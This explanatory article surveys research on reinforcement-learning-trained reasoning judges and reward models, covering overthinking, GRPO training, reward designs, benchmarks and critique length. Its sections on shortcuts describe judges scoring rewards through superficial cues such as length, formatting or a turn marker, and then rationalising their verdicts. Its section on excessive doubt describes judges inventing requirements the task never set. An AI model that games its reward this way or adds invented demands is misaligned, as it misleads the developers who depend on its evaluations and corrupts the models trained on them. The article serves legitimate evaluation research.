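# Overthinking in judges and reward models trained with reinforcement learning to reason

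## What is a reasoning judge, and what would it mean for one to overthink?

A reasoning judge is a language model that evaluates other models' answers and writes out its reasons, called the critique, before giving a verdict. The verdict may be a preference between two answers, a score, or simply "correct" or "incorrect". Since 2025 several research groups have trained such judges by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Often the reward depends only on the verdict, so training doesn't directly correct flaws in the critique. The critique might grow longer for no benefit, raise unfounded doubts about good answers, or merely justify a verdict the judge reached some other way. People tend to call all of these "overthinking", although they are different faults.

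### One question, two answers

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows most of what can go wrong. A user asks for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message that you should play your game in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100". Answer A offers four slogans, each ending in hashtags, and never mentions Tips. Answer B offers three slogans, labelled in a heading as fewer than 100 characters. Each names Tips, but none mentions playing in advance. Human experts preferred B. They faulted A for omitting the product's name, using hashtags and breaking the limit, and B for leaving out the "in advance" idea.

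Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, judged the pair. Both chose B, so they would score equally if only verdicts counted. But o3's critique included three of the four human points, while o3-mini's included none. Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, for separating the options clearly, and for labelling its ads as under 100 characters, though nobody had checked their length.

The limit is ambiguous. Three of A's four slogans run over 100 characters, but only if hashtags count. The user also never said whether the 100 meant characters or words. A judge could write a page of reasoning about this and end up either better informed or with the wrong answer.

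### Why models judge models

Developers use models as judges mainly because they need to compare models on thousands of open-ended answers, and paying people to read them all is slow and expensive. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists the common uses as benchmarking, evaluation and reward modelling. Reward modelling carries the most risk because the judge's errors affect how another model is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimizer uses those predictions to train another model, called the policy. If the judge mistakenly scores some kind of answer highly, training pushes the policy to produce more of it, whereas the same mistake on a benchmark only makes the reported result wrong.

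A program can check a sum or run a unit test, but no program can check whether a condolence letter is any good. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents reasoning judges as a way to extend the success of reasoning models to tasks like the letter. A longer-term motive is to oversee work that people cannot check at scale or at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates.

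### From a number to an argument

The older kind of reward model outputs only a number. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe it, developers copy a language model, replace its final layer with one that gives a single score $r$, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The training assumes that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

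$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

so only the difference between the scores matters. This is cheap and works quite well, but it gives you nothing to read when it fails. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, gave one such model three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates superposition, scored 4.48. A copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Length is the likely culprit, though the model itself offers no explanation.

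Prompted judges came next. Researchers showed a general chat model the answers and asked it for reasons, then a verdict. They then began to train the reasoning itself. Some had a model write many critiques and fine-tuned it on those that led to the right verdict. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs, one marked as better. EvalPlanner, from early 2025, belongs to this stage. *CAMEL* (2026) describes it as writing an evaluation plan, carrying it out, and then giving a verdict.

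Researchers began training judges with reinforcement learning in the same year, and DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM, RM-R1, Think-J and J1 appeared within months of each other. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made this practical by building pairs in which they already knew the better answer, for example by having a model answer a garbled version of the user's request. A simple rule can then check the verdict, even for requests with no single right answer, but it doesn't assess the critique. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that this type of reward arrives only at the final step, which makes it hard to tell which earlier steps deserve credit. A correct verdict can therefore reinforce the useless sentences in a judge's reasoning along with the useful ones.

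### Three jobs that share a name

Most of the judges above are pairwise, which means they choose between two answers. Pairwise judges suffer from position bias, so swapping the order of the answers can change the verdict. Careful studies therefore report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random in each order gets 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on position-consistent accuracy, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

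A pointwise judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 0 to 10. The order in which answers are presented cannot affect its scores, but two answers can tie. In correctness judging, the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, or checks it against a list of requirements (a rubric).

What counts as a fault depends heavily on the judge's task. Suppose training makes a judge harsher. A judge of correctness will start to reject correct answers. A pointwise judge that takes two points off every answer still ranks them in the same order, so ranking tests won't detect the change. A pairwise judge has to prefer one answer, so harshness does harm only when the judge is harsher on the better answer than on the worse one.

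Guessing correctly is also far easier in pairwise judging than in mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a correct final answer in mathematics is strong evidence of correct working, because there are so many possible wrong answers. A pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so bad reasoning still reaches the right one half the time. In the paper's example, a judge compares two answers to a question about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the better answer for its structure and declares both factually correct, although the human reviewer had marked the other one down for historical errors.

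### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

Overthinking has a fairly settled meaning for reasoning models in general. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the word for redundant reasoning that can go on long enough to lower performance. They attribute much of it to the model failing to recognize that it has reached a correct answer, so it keeps checking or backtracks.

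Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, test for overthinking by cutting a model's reasoning at every line break, adding a sentence that forces an immediate answer, and recording the model's answer at each cut. They treat the reasoning up to the first correct answer as sufficient and anything after it as overthinking. The extra reasoning is wasteful if the final answer is still correct (they call this "verbose") and harmful if the final answer is wrong.

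In a wasteful critique of the Tips case, the judge counts the characters, chooses B, counts again, drafts its own advertisement for comparison, and chooses B again. In a harmful critique, the judge also chooses B at first, but then considers whether "count limit 100" meant words, decides that A was within the limit after all, notes that B omitted "in advance", and switches to A.

The distinction carries over well to judges, but the test is less suited to them. Caldarella and colleagues ran it on models solving problems, mostly with images, where a correct answer at an early cut usually isn't just luck. A pairwise judge whose forced verdict was a coin toss at each of ten cuts would almost certainly reach the right verdict at least once and still finish wrong half the time. The test would then count nearly 50% of pairs as harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues address the general worry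 about luck by showing that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. That is reassuring for their problems, but a choice between two answers leaves more room for luck than almost any exam question. For a judge, you would also want to count the critiques that move from a wrong verdict to a right one, and look at the difference between that count and the count of harmful cases.

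*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judges that give the verdict first usually trained better policies than judges that write the critique first. The paper suggests this may be because a mistaken critique anchors the verdict of a weaker judge. If so, extra text can hurt because a longer critique gives the judge more chances to make a mistake that affects its verdict.

### Length, doubt and shortcuts

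The question of whether reinforcement learning makes judges overthink runs together at least three possible changes, and each one needs its own evidence.

Critique-length inflation is growth in the critique during training without a matching gain in accuracy. If a model used to write two lines about the Tips ads and now writes twenty because it has learned to count characters, it has improved, and the extra length is not inflation.

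Excessive doubt is a tendency to reject sound answers, or to abandon a correct provisional verdict, because of invented or trivial faults. Complaining that B leaves out "in advance" is fair, because the experts made the same complaint. Marking B down for lacking a web link would be excessive doubt, because the user never asked for one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found this pattern in frontier models checking work against rubrics and named it "requirement expansion", in which the judge adds demands, such as particular wording, that the rubric does not contain. It also found the opposite error, in which judges treated scraps of evidence as full compliance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, reports that judges fail mostly by accepting too much.

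A shortcut is a cue or habit that earns the training reward without the evaluation that the reward was meant to encourage. The o3-mini critique illustrates how one could work. The judge accepts without checking the claim in B's heading that the answer respects the limit. The verdict is correct, but the same habit would mislead the judge if the claim were false. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate material differences between two answers (facts, reasoning, explicit constraints) from immaterial ones such as length and decorative formatting. They worry that a judge trained with reinforcement learning learns to predict the label from immaterial differences and then writes a plausible standard to justify its prediction.

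Any of these can occur without the others. "B says it is under 100 characters, so B" is a shortcut nine words long. A critique that counts every slogan, with and without hashtags, and weighs the missing phrase in B would be long but sound. "No link, reject" is excessive doubt in three words. Even harmful overthinking need not involve doubt. *SLMJury* (2026) describes a small judge of mathematics answers that, given room to reason, follows the student's plausible steps with too little doubt and ends up agreeing with a wrong result.

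### What would show that training is to blame

The Tips case cannot show whether reinforcement learning is to blame, because o3 and o3-mini were both general models working from instructions, and they differ in many other ways. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after the training, on the same items, with the same prompt and length cap. Whitehouse and colleagues report much of this comparison for verdicts, giving scores for both the Llama models they started from and the judges they trained. They also include EvalPlanner, which was trained on the same data with DPO and so helps separate the effects of the method and the data.

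The right baseline for measuring the effect of reinforcement learning is the checkpoint from just before it starts, which papers do not always report. Many recipes first fine-tune the model on critiques written by a larger one. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 examples for this stage and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. If you compare their finished judge with the model they originally downloaded, you may attribute to reinforcement learning behavior that it learned from the larger model's critiques.

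Comparisons between two trained judges have a similar problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason with judges that only answer, using the same pairs of stories. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by supervised fine-tuning, so the two groups differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the result as a comparison of two practical pipelines.

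The items mostly come from a handful of collections:

- **RewardBench** has 2,985 prompts in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with one better and one worse answer. Guessing scores 50%. Many models now do well on it, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, offer a harder successor on which scores run about 20 points lower.
- **RM-Bench** pairs right and wrong answers that differ in subtle ways and writes each in three styles, from terse to heavily formatted. That makes nine comparisons per prompt. The hard ones put the wrong answer in the fancier style.
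- **JudgeBench**, introduced in *JudgeBench* (2024), covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Its labels rest on objective correctness instead of taste, and Whitehouse and colleagues score its 350 pairs by position-consistent accuracy.
- **PPE**, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One part holds human preferences and the other holds answers with checkable correctness. They chose its measures by testing which ones predict how well a policy turns out after training.
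- **HelpSteer3**, released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), is a set of human preferences across many tasks and languages. The annotators also wrote down their reasons.

The first four score only the verdict, not the critique. RM-Bench can still expose a judge that relies on style, because in its hard comparisons the worse response has the more elaborate style. But a judge that reaches the right verdict for some other bad reason passes all four, and detecting it requires something like the written reasons in HelpSteer3.

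## How does reinforcement learning teach a judge to reason?

Training a judge requires the same kind of data as testing one: a request, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. The judge writes several critiques of each pair, and training makes the ones that end in the labelled verdict more likely, so nobody has to write an ideal critique. Most recipes since 2025 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The recipes differ in what the judge outputs, what earns the reward, and how much the model had already learned about reasoning.

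### One training step

In the Tips advertisements example, B is the better answer. The judge receives the request, both answers and an instruction to reason before deciding. It writes a group of critiques of the pair, choosing words with some randomness so that the critiques differ. Whitehouse and colleagues used groups of only five critiques for J1, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four for DeepSeek-GRM. A program then finds the verdict in each critique and compares it with the label.

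Suppose the group has eight critiques and six of them choose B. Each of the six earns a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how well a critique did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of critique $i$, while $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this group the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A critique that chose B gets $(1-0.75)/0.433=+0.58$, and one that chose A gets $(0-0.75)/0.433=-1.73$.

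An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, write it for their judge, each critique contributes

$$L_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in critique $i$. The optimizer maximizes the average of $L_i$ over the critiques in each group and over all pairs. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the critique. Raising that average means making the tokens of the six B critiques more likely and those of the two A critiques less likely. The clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability much further than a fraction $\epsilon$ at a time.

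The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tried four values of the penalty's weight $\beta$, from 0 to 0.08, and found that the largest was the most stable. When $\beta$ was too small, DeepSeek-GRM collapsed on parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat. Whitehouse and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their 8-billion-parameter judge and dropped the penalty for the 70-billion-parameter one to encourage exploration.

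### Every token shares the advantage

GRPO gives every token in a critique the same advantage. If one of the six B critiques counts the characters in every slogan and another praises the emoji, every token in both gets +0.58, including any sentence that repeats an earlier one. If one of the two A critiques correctly observes that A never names the product, that observation gets −1.73, as does the mistake that followed it. GRPO distinguishes useful sentences from useless ones only statistically, over thousands of pairs, by how often each kind appears in critiques that reach the correct verdict.

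The factor $1/n_i$ spreads a critique's advantage over its length, so a wrong critique of 200 tokens takes a penalty of about 0.0087 per token, while a wrong critique of 800 tokens takes about 0.0022. Among right critiques, the same factor gives short ones a larger reward per token. You can't tell from the formula alone whether critiques will get longer or shorter overall.

When the rewards take only two values, the advantages depend on nothing but the share $p$ of critiques that got the higher one:

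$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero, and training on the pair only pulls the judge toward the reference model. This is a good reason to remove easy pairs, and Liu and colleagues removed those that a smaller chat model judged correctly three times out of three. If only one of the eight critiques reaches the right verdict, its advantage is +2.65, even though it may have been a lucky guess between two answers.

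A judge that guesses at random still gets a training signal from most pairs. With five critiques per pair, all five verdicts agree only one time in sixteen, so the judge receives an update on the other 94% of pairs, although chance determines which critiques the update reinforces. By contrast, a model that cannot solve a mathematics problem usually fails on every attempt and learns nothing from it. Over many pairs, the effects of chance cancel out and the judge learns whatever correlates with the label, whether that is checking facts or preferring answers with headings.

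### Rewarding the right verdict

The simplest rewards depend only on the verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues give J1 a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer and 0 otherwise. RM-R1 uses +1 and −1, as does *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains judges of the same name (RRMs).

The standard GRPO formula produces the same advantages whether a wrong verdict earns −1 or 0. With +1 and −1, the group of eight above has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts to their 8B J1 judge, its score fell from 73.4 to 70.8 on RM-Bench and rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench. They concluded that negative rewards do slight harm. But if they used the standard formula, the change couldn't have affected the advantages, and the differences are probably variation between training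 runs. In that case, a gap of two or three points between any two of these recipes may mean very little.

J1 has an optional stricter reward. Each batch contains every pair of answers in both orders, and the judge gets a reward of 1 only if it is right both times. A judge that always chooses the first answer gets the ordinary reward half the time but never gets the stricter one. The stricter reward is meant to reduce position bias, and it also makes a guess less likely to succeed.

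Much of what the judge writes before its verdict comes from the prompt. RM-R1's prompt tells the judge to classify the request as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, the judge must write a weighted list of criteria, justify them, and compare the answers against them. For reasoning, it must solve the problem itself before looking for errors. J1's prompt asks for criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. J1 reports that its judges learned to outline criteria and to compare the answers with a reference answer of their own, but the prompt had asked for both. It also reports that the judges went back to re-evaluate whether an answer was correct. The prompt did not ask for this, so it more likely came from training.

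### Rewarding scores

Some judges give scores, so the designer has to decide which scores count as right. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise version of J1 without labelled scores. They had the judge score each answer in a pair from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and gave a reward of 1 if the better answer scored higher.

DeepSeek-GRM also gives each answer its own score, from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call it pointwise, but it reads all the answers together, so their order can still matter, and they shuffle the answers when they sample several judgments. The model first writes principles for the case at hand, then critiques, then scores. The reward is +1 if the best answer gets strictly the highest score and −1 otherwise, so a tie for first place counts as an error. When there is only one answer, the score must match the label exactly.

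Rewards based on the order of scores do not constrain their overall level. If a pointwise judge becomes equally harsher on every answer, its reward stays the same, as do its results on ranking tests. The reward does not encourage this change either. DeepSeek-GRM's single-answer cases do tie the score to a fixed standard, at least for questions with checkable answers.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, tie the scores down more tightly. Their judge gives two answers scores from 1 to 10, and its reward is the sum of four terms:

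- **Format:** 1.0 if all the tags are correct and in order, −0.5 if a score falls outside the scale, and −1.0 for severe errors.
- **Relation:** 2.0 if the scores rank the answers as the label does, and −1.5 otherwise.
- **Absolute:** 1.0 if both scores match the label exactly, 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to at most 2 points, and 0 otherwise.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the label, and 0 otherwise.

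If the labelled scores are 8 and 5, the terms work out like this:

| Judge's scores | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 and 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 and 7 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The second and third rows are equally far from the label, but the judge that exaggerates the gap gets a higher reward. Even a small bonus like this can have a large effect under GRPO. If seven critiques in a group of eight get a reward of 3.6 and one gets 3.8, the size of the difference cancels out because there are only two values. The critique with the wider gap gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only one with the right verdict. Once a judge ranks a pair correctly every time, only these small terms still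 create differences in reward for training to use.

JudgeLRM's training labels come from GPT-4, so the absolute and confidence terms in its reward teach the judge to reproduce GPT-4's scores. On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, the full reward still gave a higher F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) than a version without those terms, 75.1 against 70.4. So copying GPT-4's scoring did seem to help the judge agree with people.

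Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, ask the judge for a verdict and for the strength of its preference, on a scale from 1 to 3. They kept the scale short because the model tended to push its scores to the extremes during training. The reward is

$$r=\alpha\, r_{\text{accuracy}}+\beta\, r_{\text{format}}+\gamma\, r_{\text{strength}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 or 0, the format term is 0 or −0.5, and the strength term is the distance between the predicted and labelled strengths. The printed formula adds that distance with a positive weight, which would reward the judge for larger errors, so a minus sign is presumably missing. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the 32B judge did best with $\gamma=0.2$ and the 7B judge with no strength term.

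Results differ on whether the reward needs a format term. When Huang and colleagues removed it, their 32B judge fell from 90.5 to 79.4 on RewardBench. But Chen and colleagues found no significant difference from adding one to RM-R1, and Whitehouse and colleagues found no benefit for J1. DeepSeek-GRM relies instead on its heavier drift penalty to keep the format intact. RM-R1's warm-up had already taught the format, but this can't fully explain the different results because J1 had no warm-up.

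### Recipes that score finished critiques

*Think-J* also has an offline version, in which the judge learns from stored critiques. A second model, the critic, receives the pair with the opposite of the judge's verdict and writes reasoning that leads to it. This reasoning serves as a bad example if the judge was right and a good example if it was wrong. The judge then trains on these contrasting examples with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. On Llama-3-8B, this method reached 83.2 on RewardBench, close to GRPO's 84.1.

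PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an extra model to predict rewards, reached only 73.2. The paper also reports a smaller shortfall for PPO on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the PPO figures for that model are identical to those for plain supervised fine-tuning, so one set is probably a copying error.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, speak of verifiable rewards and policy gradients, but their recipe is closer to supervised learning. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writes several critiques of each case, and a filter keeps only those with the right verdict. Smaller Qwen models learn to imitate these critiques word for word. At the verdict token alone, an extra loss pushes the probability of the right verdict above that of the wrong one by a set margin $m$:

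$$\max\big(0,\ m-\log\pi(\text{right})+\log\pi(\text{wrong})\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this from the general policy gradient, which sums the gradients of every token's log-probability and multiplies the sum by the reward. They keep only the verdict's term, arguing that the reward depends only on the verdict. Strictly, this step doesn't hold, because the words before the verdict influence it. Their terms belong in the sum, and only the terms for words after the verdict drop out. Imitating the filtered critiques partly makes up for the missing terms. In practice, CompassJudger-2 takes its style of reasoning from the larger model, so if its critiques are long-winded or too suspicious, GRPO is not the cause.

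### What the model knew before the first reward

The recipes start from very different places:

| Judge | Starting model | Warm-up | Data for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama 8B and 70B, instruction-tuned | None | 22,000 synthetic pairs |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, instruction-tuned | None | 100,000 pairs with GPT-4's scores |
| RRM | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | None | About 420,000 pairs |
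| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B to 32B, instruction-tuned | Just under 9,000 critiques from Claude and o3 | Public preference, code and mathematics pairs |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Mainly Gemma-2-27B | 1.25 million examples, including 186,000 filtered critiques | 237,000 examples |
| Think-J | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, instruction-tuned | 707 critiques from DeepSeek-R1 | About 9,800 pairs in its main runs |

*Reward Reasoning Model* stresses that its training needs no examples of reasoning. This is true of reasoning about which answer is better, but its starting models were already distilled, meaning they had learned by imitating a stronger model's output. In this case, the output was about 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. A judge built on such a model starts out with habits of lengthy checking and second-guessing, so we can learn little about the effects of judge training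 from finding those habits in the finished judge.

RM-R1 includes judges built on distilled models and judges built on ordinary instruction-tuned models, which allows a rough comparison. The distilled judges did better on RM-Bench at every size, by 2.2 points at 7B and about 5 points at 14B and 32B. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations, the instruction-tuned judges scored higher at every size, by up to 11.3 points at 7B. RM-Bench contains a lot of mathematics and code, so the distilled judges may do better on it because they are better at solving the problems.

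Three of the papers report enough to separate warm-up from reinforcement learning. The figures for RM-R1 and Think-J are RewardBench scores, and those for DeepSeek-GRM are averages over RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE:

| Judge | Neither | Warm-up only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM (Gemma-2-27B) | 66.1 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
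| Think-J (Llama-3-8B) | 68.8 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 84.1 |

The warm-up and reinforcement learning would each deliver much of the gain alone, and reinforcement learning adds less after a warm-up than it would on its own. In the RM-R1 experiments, reinforcement learning alone with the full prompt came within 0.6 points of the complete recipe on this benchmark, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient. From the original model to the finished judge, RM-R1 gains 5.6 points, DeepSeek-GRM 3.8 and Think-J 15.3. Reinforcement learning after the warm-up accounts for 2.4, 1.1 and 7.6 of those points, respectively.

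Warm-up examples can also teach a judge to argue backwards from a verdict. For RM-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted each critique and reached the wrong verdict about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues then gave o3 the failed critique and the correct verdict and had it write a new version, so about a quarter of the warm-up critiques come from a model that had been given the verdict. Liu and colleagues put the correct verdict in the prompt for some of DeepSeek-GRM's warm-up critiques, and some of those critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The warmed-up judge's score fell by 0.8 points without the hinted critiques and by 1.4 points without the unhinted ones.

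The source of the warm-up critiques affects length too. Huang and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning so long that they clipped it before training on it. Selecting the pairs with the longest reasoning gave them a worse starting point (74.2 on RewardBench) than selecting pairs at random (75.4), perhaps because the longest examples were mostly code and mathematics.

### What the labels reward by accident

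What a judge learns from being rewarded for correct verdicts depends on the pairs of answers it is trained on. J1 uses 17,000 everyday pairs, in which the worse answer is a reply to a garbled version of the request, and 5,000 mathematics pairs, in which it is a failed attempt. These labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable, but a judge can earn a lot of reward just by noticing that an answer addresses a slightly different question, and real pairs seldom differ in that way. *Reward Reasoning Model* pairs correct with incorrect attempts at questions with checkable answers to get about 180,000 of its pairs, and uses GPT-4o to label another 80,000.

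Chen and colleagues found a much cruder giveaway while preparing data for RM-R1. In about 30% of the pairs in Skywork's widely used preference collection, the worse answer contained a marker that opens a conversation turn and the better answer did not. The worse answers also tended to run over several turns. The affected pairs were mainly mathematics and code, where a judge most needs to check the working. A judge could have earned full reward on these pairs by looking for the marker, whatever it wrote in its critiques. Chen and colleagues left them out of the data.

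### What the rewards leave out

None of these rewards depends on whether the critique is true. A judge can invent an error in the worse answer, miscount the characters in a slogan, or give a reason that played no part in its decision, and still receive the full reward if the verdict and the tags are right. Some training recipes from 2026 add a reward for the critique itself, for example for matching the reasons that human annotators wrote down.

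The main versions of these rewards contain no term for length, though developers do cap the output. Whitehouse and colleagues set the limit at 4,096 tokens for J1, and Chen and colleagues set it at 2,048 for JudgeLRM. A critique that hits the cap before reaching a verdict can't be rewarded for its verdict, so training encourages the judge to finish within the cap but not to finish any sooner.

Designers who considered a length term in the reward meant it to encourage longer reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested one in a side experiment with JudgeLRM, adding 0.2 for reasoning of more than 120 tokens and subtracting 1.0 for reasoning that reached the length limit. Agreement with human labels stayed at 78.3%, but the F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3. Huang and colleagues decided against encouraging longer reasoning in Think-J because they had seen that it didn't necessarily make the judge more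 accurate.

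## Do critiques grow longer during training?

None of the main verdict rewards depends on length, so developers have to measure whether critiques grow, and their results differ. One family of judges wrote more and more as training went on, another levelled off at a few hundred tokens, and a judge of answers about images began to produce reasoning that never ended. The results differ partly because the judges had different starting models, tasks and token caps. The way GRPO divides its loss by output length may also contribute.

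### The curves

JudgeLRM is the clearest case of critiques growing longer during training. Chen and colleagues found that both the reasoning and the whole output got longer with more training steps, and that the 7B judge wrote more than the 3B one. Model size may not explain that difference, because the 7B judge also trained at more than three times the learning rate and may have changed more during training as a result. The 7B judge's longer critiques came with no visible advantage on JudgeLM's test set, where it agreed with 83.74% of GPT-4's labels and the 3B judge agreed with 83.72%. On PandaLM, which has human labels, the 7B judge's F1 was 3 points higher.

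JudgeLRM's critiques were probably still short. Chen and colleagues tested a bonus for reasoning of more than 120 tokens and described it as encouraging slightly longer answers, which suggests that critiques written without the bonus were close to that length.

The length of J1's critiques levelled off during training. In the 8B runs that Whitehouse and colleagues plotted, most of the pairwise judges converged at around 500 tokens and the pointwise judge at 300 to 400. They attribute the gap to the pointwise judge having nothing to compare. Ranking two answers still takes the pointwise judge 600 to 800 tokens, because it writes a separate critique for each. The pairwise judges' training reward also rose steadily and then levelled off.

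Whitehouse and colleagues trained a variant of J1 with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choice of words varied. The judge's output became longer and more repetitive, and its scores fell on all six of their measures, including from 85.7 to 84.1 on RewardBench. The bonus, rather than the reward for correct verdicts, caused this critique-length inflation.

The most dramatic case is *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL models to pick the best of two to four answers to a question about an image. The models first learned to imitate long reasoning from a text-only reasoning model, which made their outputs much longer, and were then trained with GRPO. Initially, GRPO brought only marginal improvement. On held-out questions, the reward for choosing correctly kept rising, but the reward for correct formatting stalled or fell. When Pi and colleagues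 read the outputs that had failed on format, they found two main faults: repetition, and reasoning that was far too long or never ended.

MR. Judge's reward formula helps explain how accuracy could rise while the format broke down. A correct choice earned 0.9 and correct formatting only 0.1, so a rambling output kept most of its reward as long as a program could still find the right choice in it. Pi and colleagues suspect that the models handled long outputs badly because they had seen little long text in pretraining. The researchers eventually solved the problem by adding a length limit to the reward.

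The evidence for the RRM judges is indirect. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares the 32B judge with the distilled model it started from by counting the outputs that contain certain phrases. The share with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" rose from 52.75% to 63.28%, and the share with phrases such as "alternatively" rose from 33.73% to 40.63%. Longer outputs have more chances to contain any given phrase, so growth alone could explain both increases. But the share with phrases such as "break this down" fell from 16.86% to 8.40%, which growth would not explain. Training must therefore have changed the style of the critiques, whether or not it made them longer.

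In one of the paper's examples, the two models compare programs that test whether a number is a power of three. The starting model examines each program and decides, while the trained judge writes "perhaps I'm missing something. Let me think again" twice before choosing.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports clear growth in the outputs of an agentic code judge, which works through a case over several turns instead of writing a single critique. The outputs became long enough to slow training, and the average reward fell late in the run. A second run from the same checkpoint, with a control on length, had fewer timeouts and avoided the decline. Because the two runs share a starting point, they are better evidence of harmful growth than any of the other curves. But they don't show that longer reasoning made the judgments worse, because timed-out attempts may account for much of the lost reward.

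| Judge | Starting model | Output cap | Length during training | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM 3B | Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 2,048 tokens | Rises | 51.6 to 72.1 (PandaLM, F1) |
| JudgeLRM 7B | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 2,048 tokens | Rises, and is longer than at 3B | 59.8 to 75.1 (PandaLM, F1) |
| J1 8B, pairwise | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 4,096 tokens | Settles near 500 tokens | 32.3 to 42.0 (JudgeBench, position-consistent) |
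| J1 8B, pointwise | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 4,096 tokens | Settles at 300 to 400 tokens | 46.3 to 57.7 (JudgeBench, position-consistent) |
| MR. Judge 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after warm-up | No limit in the original reward | Jumps in the warm-up, then runs away | 70.3 to 75.5 (VL-RewardBench, finished judge) |
| RRM 32B | Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 8,192 tokens | Indirect signs of growth | 91.2 after training (RewardBench) |

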